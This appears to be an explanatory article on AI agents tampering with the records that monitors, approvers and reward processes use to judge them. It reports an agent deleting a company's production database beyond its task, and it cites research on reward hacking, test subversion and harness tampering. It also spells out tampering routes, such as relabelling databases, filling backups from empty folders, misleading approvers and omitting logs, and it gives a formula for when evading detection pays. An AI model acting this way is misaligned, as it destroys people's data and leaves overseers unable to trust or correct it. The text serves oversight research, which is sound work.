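# How AI agents can alter the information their overseers judge them by

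## How overseers judge an agent from recorded context

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other programs over a network or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, uses this working definition. Most agents have a language model at their centre. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the model takes in information about its surroundings, plans a step, calls a tool and checks the outcome.

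Most agents work under some oversight. An overseer is any person, program or model that approves, blocks, scores or reviews what an agent does. A monitor is an automatic overseer that checks an agent's actions or records. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step, and that 73% had some human involvement. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls and could look only at single tool calls. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

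Overseers rarely watch an agent's conduct directly. They judge a proposed action together with recorded context, the labels, logs, test results or summaries that describe the situation, and this context often determines their judgment. For example, sending code to a repository, the shared store of a project's files, is routine if the repository belongs to the team but a leak if it is open to the public, even though the command may look much the same. For this reason, the automatic approver in Anthropic's coding agent now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

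According to the same announcement, Claude Code asked its user to approve each action by default until August 2026. On most individual and team plans, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, now decides instead. Users had been approving 97% of requests, many probably by reflex. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working on a study project and had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so developers may refuse such commands more often. But the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people stop reading requests closely after a long run of them.

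An automatic overseer does not tire in this way, but it depends entirely on its inputs. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, including whether a repository was public and what unsaved work it held. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. The added context improved the classifier's decisions, but it also meant that more records had to be accurate.

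### The deletion request

Suppose a company uses an agent to clear out databases that it no longer needs. The agent cannot delete anything on its own authority. It submits a request, and a small program permits the deletion if three recorded values are right:

environment = test, backup = complete, ticket = approved

The first value marks the database as one developers use for trials, rather than a production database, which serves real customers. The second means that a backup program has finished copying the data. The third means that a person has approved the deletion in the system staff use for change requests. Security engineers call a named value like these an attribute, and they use the term attribute-based access control (ABAC) for granting or denying requests by applying rules to attributes.

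The program looks up the three values and compares them with the rule. It does not open the database to find out whose data is inside or try to restore the backup. If *a* is the requested action and *x* is the three recorded values, the decision is a function *f*(*a*, *x*). The facts themselves, *w*, are not an input to *f*, so the rule protects the company's data only as far as *x* accurately reflects *w*.

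| Input | Who normally writes it | Could the agent write it? | What a false value would permit, if the other two conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| environment = test | The engineer or set-up program that creates the database | Yes, if its account can edit database labels | Deletion of a live database that customers depend on |
| backup = complete | The backup program, when it finishes | Yes, if it runs the backups itself or can edit the status field | Deletion of the only usable copy of the data |
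| ticket = approved | A manager or database owner | Only if its account can change a ticket's status | Deletion that nobody with authority agreed to |

The last column matters because the rule requires all three values. If a request meets two of the conditions, changing one field is enough to get it approved.

Values can be false without bad intent. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019), in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, observe that when a requester has a wrong attribute value, "whether through complacency, error, delay, or malice, the result is the same": the system gives access it should not. Agents can also misjudge what they are dealing with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, including the honest mistake of treating a shared resource as if it were only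 for testing.

Real deletions have gone wrong on these points. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Information Age reported the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal version of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It then found an unrelated connection to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, that allowed deletions, and used it to delete a storage volume containing both the production data and the latest backups. Railway eventually recovered the recent data, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

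Nobody tampered with anything in that case, and no check like the three-part rule was in place. Of the rule's parts, an accurate environment label on the volume would have stopped the deletion, but an accurate backup field probably would not have, because the backup was complete and stored on the volume the agent was deleting. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a similar accident from July 2026, in which an agent mistook a production database for a test one and the backups restored only part of the data.

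### What overseers read

Oversight inputs are the records an overseer uses to judge an agent. They vary considerably in how directly they record the facts.

System state is the recorded context closest to the actual situation. A program measures it at the moment of decision, for example by checking the size of a database or whether a folder contains unsaved changes. Nobody has to remember to update a measurement, which removes one common source of error. But agents constantly alter system state for good reasons, because their ordinary work is changing files and databases.

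A label records a judgement that someone made earlier. An engineer may have been right to label a database `environment = test` when creating it, but the label would not have changed if a colleague later loaded customer records into the database.

A log is a program's running record of events. A transcript covers an agent's whole session and can include the user's instructions, the model's messages, and each tool call and its result. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor that OpenAI runs on its internal coding agents reads all of this material. However, *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that although cryptographic methods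 can show that a record has not changed since it was sealed, the record may have been false from the start or may omit events that nobody captured.

Test results are the usual evidence that software works. They are convenient for an overseer because they reduce a long piece of work to a pass or a fail, but they are only as reliable as the tests. An agent that writes code often has access to the tests too, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) lists subverting tests among the misbehaviour its researchers found in coding tasks.

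A manager who reads a half-page summary of a four-hour session learns only what its writer noticed and thought worth including. That writer is now often another model. Brömme discusses audit agents, which review records and report their findings to management, and argues that such a finding is a claim like any other, since the audit agent may be faulty or have received manipulated inputs.

Reports written by the agent being judged are the furthest from the facts. Brömme calls such reports useful but insufficient, and Hu and colleagues place self-reported attributes at the lowest of three levels of confidence. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane took the list as evidence that several safeguards had failed together. The list may well have been accurate, but it came from the same model that had just deleted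 the database, and it would need checking against Railway's records.

In Anthropic's original design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but a filter removed everything else the agent had written. The engineers worried that an agent could use its own text to get an action approved, for instance by asserting that the user had already agreed. The filter also removed tool outputs, which may contain hostile instructions from outside. Anthropic acknowledges that if an agent asks to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. OpenAI's monitor receives the material needed to check this, but it also receives more text that the agent wrote. Neither choice is clearly right for every purpose, and the two systems do different jobs. Anthropic's classifier decides whether to allow an action before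 it runs, while OpenAI's monitor looks for problematic conduct to bring to human reviewers.

A record's form does not always show which kind it is. The field backup = complete looks like a label. Its value rests on a measurement if the backup program wrote it, but it is the agent's own report if the agent ran the backup and then filled in the field. The deletion program would treat both the same way. Telling them apart requires provenance, a record of who or what produced a piece of information and whether anyone verified it.

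### Reading, writing and indirect influence

An agent can be related to an oversight input in several ways, with different risks. It may be able to read the input. The deletion agent, for example, can look up a database's environment label, see that it is "production", and drop the request. This is harmless and usually desirable, since an agent that could not read labels would make more mistakes. But reading the label also shows the agent which value would prevent a request from being approved.

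If an agent's account has write access to labels, the agent can change a label from "production" to "test" and then submit its request. Hu and colleagues rule this out for access control in general, saying that a requester must not be able to manipulate the decision by modifying an object's attributes. Direct write access is fairly easy to find, because the system's permission settings list who can change which field.

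Indirect influence is harder to spot. Suppose only the backup program can write the backup field, but the agent chooses which folder the program copies. If the agent chooses an empty folder, the program still runs without an error and sets the field to complete. Similarly, if a nightly script labels databases by name, an agent that can rename them can change their labels. The agent can even influence the human approval if it writes the ticket's description. A manager who approves a ticket to "remove unused test data" has really given approval, but based on a false description. In each case, the permission settings would show that the agent has no write access to the field, so the third column of the table understates what an agent could do.

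The company wants much of the agent's indirect influence on the record. For example, an agent that starts a proper backup also causes the field to change to "complete", and the field is then correct. Roughly, an agent tampers when the change it causes means the record no longer reflects the facts in the way the overseer assumes.

### Reward as a form of judgement

Overseers also judge AI systems during training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the machinery that produces the score a reward process. It typically includes a reward function, usually a computer program, and a mechanism that collects the function's input. It may also include a way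 for people to update the function.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about. The reward at time *t* is

*R*ₜ = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area)

The formula needs something to count the stones, and if the count is wrong, the reward is wrong too, even if the formula is sensible. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind.

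The information that goes into a score is therefore an oversight input, like a label or a log. The company in the deletion example might train its agent by awarding a point for every deletion whose record shows the three required values. The scoring program would then be an overseer, and it would check the same three fields as the program that grants permission. Unlike an approval, which settles one request, a reward also changes what the agent tends to do afterwards.

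Researchers in security engineering and in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, came to this problem separately. Hu and colleagues build on earlier standards and guides for access control, and their typical case is an employee who must not be able to change their own security clearance. Everitt and colleagues draw on writing about AI safety, including 2011 work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on the "delusion box", a device through which an agent controls its own observations. Hu and colleagues mostly ask who can change an attribute, and they are as concerned about carelessness as about malice. Everitt and colleagues ask whether changing an input would bring the agent more reward, since a system trained towards higher scores could come to tamper without any ill will.

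## What counts as tampering with an overseer's inputs

Running a backup and editing the backup field directly can leave the same value in that field, so an exact definition of tampering has to depend on more than the value.

### A relation outside its intended range

Everitt and colleagues locate the difference in the relation between facts and records. They write what a reward function observes as

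*O* = *O*(*S*; θ)

Here *S* is the task-relevant state, meaning the facts that matter for the task, and θ is whatever determines how those facts appear in the observation *O*. For the backup field, *S* is whether a usable copy of the data exists, *O* is the value in the field, and θ covers which program writes the field, what it checks and who else can edit it. An agent tampers with an input when it pushes θ outside the range the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues wrote this definition for reward functions, but it applies equally well to a monitor or a manager because it does not depend on what the overseer does with *O*.

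An agent that runs a backup changes the fact *S*, and the observation *O* changes as a result. An agent that edits the status field leaves *S* as it was and changes θ, the relation between *S* and *O*. Everitt and colleagues describe this relation, somewhat loosely, as the effect that a change in *S* would have on *O*. This suggests testing for tampering by asking whether the field would have shown a failed backup. It would have if the agent had left the field alone, but after the edit it reads "complete" whether or not the backup succeeded.

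A version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid illustrates the definition. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, and the fake stays there as the agent walks about. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area, so it never has to move a real diamond.

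### Tampering with the rule, and gaming it

An agent can also leave the inputs alone and change the program that processes them. The user relies on certain conditions for the scoring program to match the intended one, or come to match it. Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering as influencing the program by making one of those conditions fail. In their grid version, the program at first wrongly rewards rocks, and the agent's visit to the user's square corrects it. Other squares flip the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. The agent tampers if it steps on those squares or if it walks around the user to avoid the correction. The deletion agent would do something similar if it removed the ticket condition from the permission program or blocked an engineer's repair to it.

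Rule tampering is probably easier to test for than input tampering. An engineer can run a scoring program on any example and compare the result with the expected one. It is harder to test whether records would match the facts in every situation, because the records depend on the state of the world, which nobody can set at will.

Gaming leaves both the rule and its inputs intact. An agent that earns a point for each approved deletion could create empty test databases, back them up, obtain tickets for them and delete them all day. Every record would be true and the program unaltered, but the company would gain nothing. Everitt and colleagues sometimes use "gaming" more loosely and count input tampering as a kind of gaming. A sharper distinction is more useful. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), for example, distinguishes exploiting existing flaws in a reward from altering the scoring or the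 assessment itself.

Gaming and tampering need different remedies. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) separates two assumptions that designers usually make together. Feedback is accurate if what the designer supplies reflects what the designer wants, and it is secure if it reaches the agent unaltered. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, while tampering exploits insecure feedback. In one example, an AI system manages an economy and is rewarded for good figures on unemployment, inflation and output. If it sacrifices something that the list of indicators leaves out, it is gaming, and a better list would help. If it influences survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment does not, it is tampering, and a better list would not help.

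Current language models both game rewards and tamper with overseers' inputs in small test worlds. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had GPT-5-mini play a boat race in which certain squares pay a reward. The model gamed the reward by repeatedly stepping on and off one of those squares instead of going round the course. The tampering example is a gardening task in which one square makes every tomato look watered. There, the same model averaged 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on a hidden measure of how well it did the job. The prompts never stated the goal of either task, so these results are not evidence that the model was defying instructions.

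### Why the definition needs the designer's intentions

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of moving to state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The agent picks actions to maximize its expected total reward.

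A standard Markov decision process does not mark one part of the state as a record and another part as the fact it records. In the grid, the squares that alter the reward have no special label. Stepping on them leads to more reward later, as does pushing a diamond into the goal area. Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can identify reward function tampering from the process alone. One also has to know which part of the environment serves as the reward function and which conditions the user was counting on.

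Whether changing an input counts as tampering can depend on whose judgement the input is supposed to reflect. Suppose two companies have identical databases and identical agents. One has its agent correct out-of-date labels, while the other lets only engineers set labels, because it wants a person's judgement behind each one. Both agents then make the same change, relabelling a database from "production" to "test" when it really is a test database. But at the second company, the permission program now treats the agent's opinion as an engineer's, and if an engineer disagreed, the label would no longer show it.

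Whether a change to an overseer's inputs counts as tampering depends on the designer's intentions, not the agent's. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, show that an auditor can identify tampering without considering the agent's motive. They study agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that runs a model and scores and stores its results. In one example, two lines in a mostly harmless edit replace the recorded accuracy with a fixed 1.0. Wang and colleagues classify such edits by which of seven obligations they violate. For example, a record must match the result it represents, every required item must be present, and each item must carry its true source. An auditor can check each of these by comparing the system before and after the edit.

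The obligations are still somebody's requirements, and it is not always obvious which one an edit breaks. When Wang and colleagues planted tampering edits alongside matched harmless ones, the model Claude Opus 5 told them apart with about 90% accuracy but named the violated obligation with only about 50% accuracy. If a designer never settled what the agent was allowed to do, such as whether it could rename databases, there may be no right answer about whether a given change was allowed.

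### "The agent maximised the reward it was given"

A common objection is that an agent built to maximise reward has done nothing wrong by maximising it, and that "tampering" is only a name for results the designers dislike.

Kumar and colleagues answer this with a model they call a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. It starts from an ordinary decision process whose reward function *r* describes the real task. Whoever builds the agent then chooses a separate feedback function δ for it to learn from. At each step the agent takes an action and submits a query *K*, which may be as simple as "how good was that action?". The true feedback *D* and the feedback the agent observes, *D̃*, are

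*D* = δ(*S*, *K*)

*D̃* = *c*(*S*′, *K*, *D*)

where *S* is the state when the agent submits the query, *S*′ is the next state, and *c* is a corruption function. Because *c* depends on the state of the world, and the agent's actions affect that state, the agent can change *D̃* without changing *D*. Its designers evaluate it on *r*.

The objection is correct about *D̃* but does not apply to *r*. It implicitly assumes a standard decision process, where a single reward both defines success and trains the agent, so the two cannot differ. In a post announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues wrote that the objection "typically assumes the wrong framing". The objection is right that an agent of this kind has not malfunctioned, since the fault lies in how people arranged its feedback.

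The quality of this answer depends on how well *r* is defined. In a simulation, researchers write *r* themselves. For a personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define it as the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences before any manipulation, which nobody can measure. The deletion case is easier because an engineer can find out whether customers are using a database.

### Hard cases

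| What the agent does | Is it tampering? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a camera that it also uses to see | No | The designer expects the view to change as the agent moves |
| Tapes a picture over the lens | Yes | The image no longer depends on what is in the room |
| Relabels a production database as test | Yes | The label changes while the facts stay the same |
| Really moves the data to a test system | No, though it may be gaming | The label follows a real change |
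| Omits a log entry | Yes, if the overseer takes the log to be complete | A gap then wrongly indicates that nothing happened |
| Writes a true status update | Usually not | The value normally depends on the fact |
| Persuades a reviewer with a true but selective report | It depends on what the reviewer takes the report to be | A report can be accurate line by line and still mislead |

Whether turning a camera counts as tampering depends on the camera. Turning a fixed security camera that watches the agent's workspace to face the wall is tampering, though the same movement may not be with another camera. Holding a picture in front of a camera is harder to classify, because the camera still shows what is in front of it and so its relation to the full state of the world is intact. Everitt and colleagues therefore define θ by the task-relevant features alone. Under this definition, if the overseer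 wants to count diamonds, the picture is tampering because the overseer can no longer track the diamonds through the camera.

A true record can also be the product of tampering. Suppose an agent sets a backup field to "complete" without checking, and the backup has in fact finished. The field is correct, but it would have read the same if the backup had failed. An agent whose job is to report on backups, and which checks the copy before writing "complete", is not tampering, because its entry depends on whether the backup finished.

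Omissions are harder to classify, because agents fail to record things for many reasons. Stopping the logging program is clearly tampering. But an agent might fill a disk with its ordinary output until the logging program fails, or notice that logging has crashed and carry on working. Kumar and colleagues admit they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that fails to preserve the conditions it needs. The most practical solution is probably to tell the agent in advance which conditions it must preserve. If its instructions include keeping the log running, carrying on without the log falls outside the intended range.

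An agent tampers with an overseer's inputs when it alters the record the overseer reads, whether or not this persuades the overseer. Forging a log is therefore tampering even if the log convinces nobody, but persuading a manager with an accurate and complete report is not. Research on manipulation focuses instead on effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tracks changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user.

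A selective report can be tampering or persuasion, depending on what the manager takes it to be. Suppose the agent reports that the backup is complete and that the database has had no errors for a month, but leaves out that a customer logged in yesterday. If the manager believes the report covers everything relevant to the decision, the omission breaks the relation the manager relies on, so it is tampering. If the manager knows that the agent is only arguing for deletion, as a lawyer would for a client, it is persuasion, though perhaps manipulative.

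The permission program treats `ticket = approved` as a sign that an informed manager agreed. An agent that misleads the manager changes how that input is produced, so it can be tampering with the program's input even if one would say it only persuaded the manager. Kumar and colleagues count any gap between the user's reported and idealised preferences as corruption, including gaps due to biased information. For approvals, a narrower test seems workable, which is whether the agent misled the approver about the facts the approver is supposed to vouch for.

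### Changing a feature or improving what it measures

Moving the data to a test system is not always as innocent as it looks in the table, even though the label ends up true. The agent might move all the customers to a new service, so that the old database holds only leftover copies that can be used for testing. Or it might move the live database, customers included, onto a server in the test environment, where a nightly script labels it "test" because of its location. The label correctly describes where the database is in both cases, but deletion is safe only in the first.

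Research on strategic classification deals with this problem. It studies how people adapt when they know the rule that will judge them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider someone with features *x* who faces a classifier *f* and can make a change *a* at a cost *c*(*a*; *x*). The person picks the change that makes

*f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*)

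as large as possible. What the decision-maker cares about is a true quality *Y*. The improvement that a rule encourages is the average of *Y* after everyone has adapted, minus the average before. If the figure is positive the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise Miller and colleagues say that it encourages gaming. Their sense of gaming is wide. It covers faking a feature, and also really changing a feature that makes no difference to *Y*.

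In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. The company gets better engineers if contributing improves their skills, but not if good engineers merely tend to contribute. Data from before the rule could look the same in either case. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about loans. A higher income may help someone repay, while education may correlate with repayment only because both reflect social background. An applicant who puts effort into a feature that only correlates with repayment becomes a false positive.

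A test environment label is a good sign that data is safe to delete, because engineers normally put unimportant data in test environments. But being in a test environment does not make data unimportant. A rule that allows deletion there can work well for years and then fail once an agent has a reason to move data into a test environment.

Choosing better attributes is also hard. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as working out the causal structure behind the features. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that earlier methods require domain knowledge that is often unavailable. It avoids this requirement by assuming that the observed relation between features and outcome still holds when people change their features. That assumption fails for a live database on a test server.

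A rule based only on an effect of the desired quality can still work. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the classifier uses only a consequence of *Y* but still encourages improvement, because changing the cause and the consequence together is easier than changing the consequence alone. The same could be true of the backup field. If running a proper backup is the easiest way to make the field read "complete", an agent that wants that result will run one.

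### When a helpful assistant hides something

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a well-aligned agent can hide information from a person. In the paper's model, a human and an AI assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, so they have no conflict of interest. Only the human knows what the reward favours, and each of them sees only part of the world. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it takes an action when another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human strictly more information. One observation gives strictly more information than another if the second could be generated from the first without knowing the state of the world, but not the reverse.

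In some of these games, every optimal pair of strategies requires the assistant to interfere. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Only some versions are compatible with the user's other software. The assistant can see which ones, but it can only hide entries from the list. Its best strategy is to hide the incompatible versions so that the user picks one that works.

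Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons for interference. One is to pass on private knowledge, and another is to learn what the human wants. In their example of the second, a user cares a lot whether a computing job runs on a GPU machine or a CPU machine, but is choosing between two CPU machines. By making one of them look like a GPU machine, the assistant learns this preference, which matters for later jobs.

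The remaining reason is human error. For example, a user must choose between two command options. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better, leaving the user with an expected value of 4 for that option. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected value), so they make more mistakes when the options look close in value. With β = 1, the user gets about 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the manual. The gain from using the summary is small and depends on this model of error, but it occurs even though neither party has private information.

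Better communication removes much of the need for this interference. If the assistant can message the user freely, it never needs to hide anything to convey what it knows, and if messages run both ways, it does not need to disguise choices to learn the user's preferences. The user's knowledge of the assistant also matters, because a user who knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the filtered list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of strategies without interference always exists, if one judges the assistant's whole strategy rather than its individual actions.

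Interference and tampering therefore overlap but are not the same. A filter that the user knows about is within the intended range of θ, but applying the same filter secretly changes what "available versions" means. Some interference is trivial. For example, an assistant that does not try a door it knows is locked interferes, in the whole-strategy sense, because trying the door would have shown the human that it was locked. Tampering can also occur without interference. If an agent swapped the labels "test" and "production" on every database, it would destroy no information, since anyone who knew of the swap could reverse it, but the permission program would start approving the deletion of production databases.

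Treating all interference as misconduct would rule out summaries and filters, which overseers need. Emmons and colleagues suggest that not all interference is inherently bad, and that systems could disclose it and let users override it. But their results should not be used to excuse much interference in oversight, because they assume an assistant that shares the human's goals, and overseers are there largely because nobody can be sure of that. A stricter rule seems right for oversight inputs. An agent may shorten or filter a record if it discloses this and leaves the original where the overseer can read it, and undisclosed filtering counts as tampering whatever the motive. Following this rule would take reviewers some time. In the example with the two machines, the agent would openly ask which type the user prefers instead of using a trick to find out.

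## When an agent gains by tampering

An agent has a tampering incentive when it can tamper with a record and would get more of what it optimises by doing so. A system in training usually optimises reward, while an agent at work may optimise finishing a task, such as clearing every database on a list. Even if the deletion agent can tamper with the records, it has nothing to gain from doing so when every database on its list really is a test database with a finished backup and an approved ticket, because the permission program will let it proceed on the true records.

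### The argument premise by premise

The argument that an agent has such an incentive needs five premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

- The agent can affect an oversight input.
- The input affects the overseer's judgement.
- The judgement affects how much the agent obtains of what it optimises.
- The agent can find the tampering step and carry it out.
- Tampering costs the agent less than it yields.

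Suppose the deletion agent's list includes a live database labeled "production". All five premises hold in this case: the agent's account can edit labels, the permission program reads them, the agent cannot finish its list without permission, changing the label takes one command, and nobody checks labels afterwards.

Some arrangements remove an agent's ability to tamper or its reason to. Everitt and colleagues point out that reward tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. A system that learns from an archive of past episodes cannot change the archived scores, although Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over to such training in some form. An agent has no reason to slant its summary if its manager ignores the summary and inspects the database instead. And if a monitor's findings never affect the agent's permissions or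 training, the agent gains nothing by deceiving the monitor.

The premise about ability has probably changed most over time. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but opportunities for it already existed. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable player could in principle set its own score. An agent may not have to understand such a bug to exploit it. If it tries enough sequences, it may find the right one by accident, and training then makes that sequence more likely. An agent that regularly edits code and settings depends much less on luck to find a way to tamper.

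### A rough condition for when tampering pays

Let *p*₀ be the chance of approval if the agent leaves the records alone, and *p*₁ the chance if it tampers. *V* is the value of approval to the agent, *c* the effort of tampering, *q* the chance that someone detects it, and *L* the penalty if they do. Tampering then pays when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V* > *c* + *qL*

This inequality is only an illustration, and real agents may not calculate anything like it. The table starts with *p*₀ = 0.2, *p*₁ = 0.9, *V* = 10, *c* = 1 and *L* = 20. It shows what happens at two detection rates, and then when one other number changes.

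| Case | Gain, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V* | Cost, *c* + *qL* | Does tampering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.1 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| *q* = 0.4 | 7 | 9 | No |
| *q* = 0.4, but approval is worth 30 | 21 | 9 | Yes |
| *q* = 0.1, but honest requests succeed 80% of the time | 1 | 3 | No |

With the original numbers, tampering no longer benefits the agent once the detection rate reaches 30%. A rate that deters tampering to win a minor approval may be too low to deter it for a valuable one. The agent also gains most from tampering when honest records would probably not win approval, which is when the overseer most needs accurate records.

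The inequality assumes that an agent keeps its approval even if someone later catches the tampering. If detection also cancels the approval, the gain shrinks to ((1 − *q*)*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V*, and the break-even detection rate falls from 30% to about 21%. So a check that runs before the deletion deters tampering more than an audit a week later with the same detection rate.

*L* includes only losses in what the agent optimises. The company may lose customers when it discovers a forged label, but unless the discovery also lowers the agent's reward or stops it from finishing its task, *L* is zero and the risk of detection doesn't deter the agent. If an agent learned to tamper in training, the relevant *q* is the detection rate in training. An agent that tampered there without being caught may keep tampering after deployment, even where overseers would probably catch it.

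### Ruling incentives out with diagrams

Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what in a decision. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it is trying to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

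One chain in a diagram of the deletion case would be

action → label → approval → reward

A second chain would run from the action to the state of the database, then to the label and the approval. The company wants its agent to earn reward through this chain, by retiring databases properly.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. In a causal diagram, effects follow the arrows, so changing the label can be an instrumental goal only if the label lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. Removing the arrow from action to label breaks that path.

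If a record that the agent itself reads can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the record is to make it more informative. False entries in a private notebook, for example, would only worsen the agent's own decisions.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, a programmer might have left the ticket field in the permission program's input even though the rule ignores its value. The diagram would still contain a path through the ticket, but the agent would gain nothing by forging a ticket. Establishing an incentive also requires numbers, such as how much tampering changes the chance of approval and what that change is worth.

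A proof that an agent cannot gain by tampering depends on the diagram being accurate. An engineer who forgets that a nightly script labels databases based on their names will leave out the arrow from the agent's renaming command to the label, and will wrongly conclude that the agent cannot influence the label. Everitt and colleagues state that the diagrams encode assumptions about causal relationships. Checking those assumptions is likely to be most of the work in a real company.

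### Rocks, diamonds and two ways to cheat

The rocks-and-diamonds grid makes both kinds of path concrete. In the version with a changeable scoring program, the reward at time *t* is

*R*ₜ = *d*ₜ × (diamonds in the goal area) + *k*ₜ × (rocks in the goal area)

where *d*ₜ and *k*ₜ are settings that can each be −1 or +1. The designers intend *d* = +1 and *k* = −1, but the settings start the wrong way round, and the agent can either let the user correct them or flip them itself.

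Everitt and colleagues find that an optimal standard agent sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In a simplified grid with one rock and one diamond, the most the agent can get under the intended values is a reward of 1 per time step, by having only the diamond in the goal area. With both values at +1, it can bring in the rock as well and get 2 per step.

The detour is worthwhile only if the episode is long enough. Suppose the honest agent would finish with *N* steps remaining and so earn about *N*, while flipping the setting and fetching the rock takes ten more steps. The tampering agent then earns about 2(*N* − 10), which is more than *N* when *N* is above 20.

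The agent behaves this way because a standard learner maximises the sum of the rewards it will actually observe, and each reward is scored by the settings in force at the time. A plan that changes the settings can therefore count as a good plan. (Agents that score their plans differently behave differently, and are covered with the remedies.) In the diagram, the path runs from an early action through the later settings to the later rewards. Everitt and colleagues therefore first claim that a standard agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. One exception is a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward, since no change could improve on it.

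Michael Cohen doubts that this version of the problem is real for agents that plan with an explicit model of the world. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he argues that if designers give such an agent its reward function, the agent has no need to model that function and so will never represent it as something its actions could change. This challenges the premise that the agent can find the tampering step. The argument does not help in the grid, where the settings are squares that the agent can walk on and learn about, and it would not help much in a company if the scoring program sits in a repository that the agent edits.

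In the version with fake diamonds, the agent's action changes the relation between the world and the observation, which changes the observation and then the reward. The agent can gather the real diamond in only two moves, one up and one to the right, but the fakes give more reward. An easy task therefore does not remove the incentive to tamper if tampering yields more reward than success. Everitt and colleagues' sixth claim, the counterpart of their first, is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

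### Agents that need to see

An agent that covers its camera with pictures of diamonds can no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent and its reward function use the same observation, the agent has some reason to keep it accurate, because its later actions depend on it. This affects the premise that the agent gains more by tampering than it loses, since poor information increases the loss, *c* in the inequality.

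How much it raises *c* depends on what the agent still needs to know. In the grid, the loss is small because the agent only has to walk to the goal area after adding the fakes. The loss would matter more to a robot that had to keep finding new diamonds.

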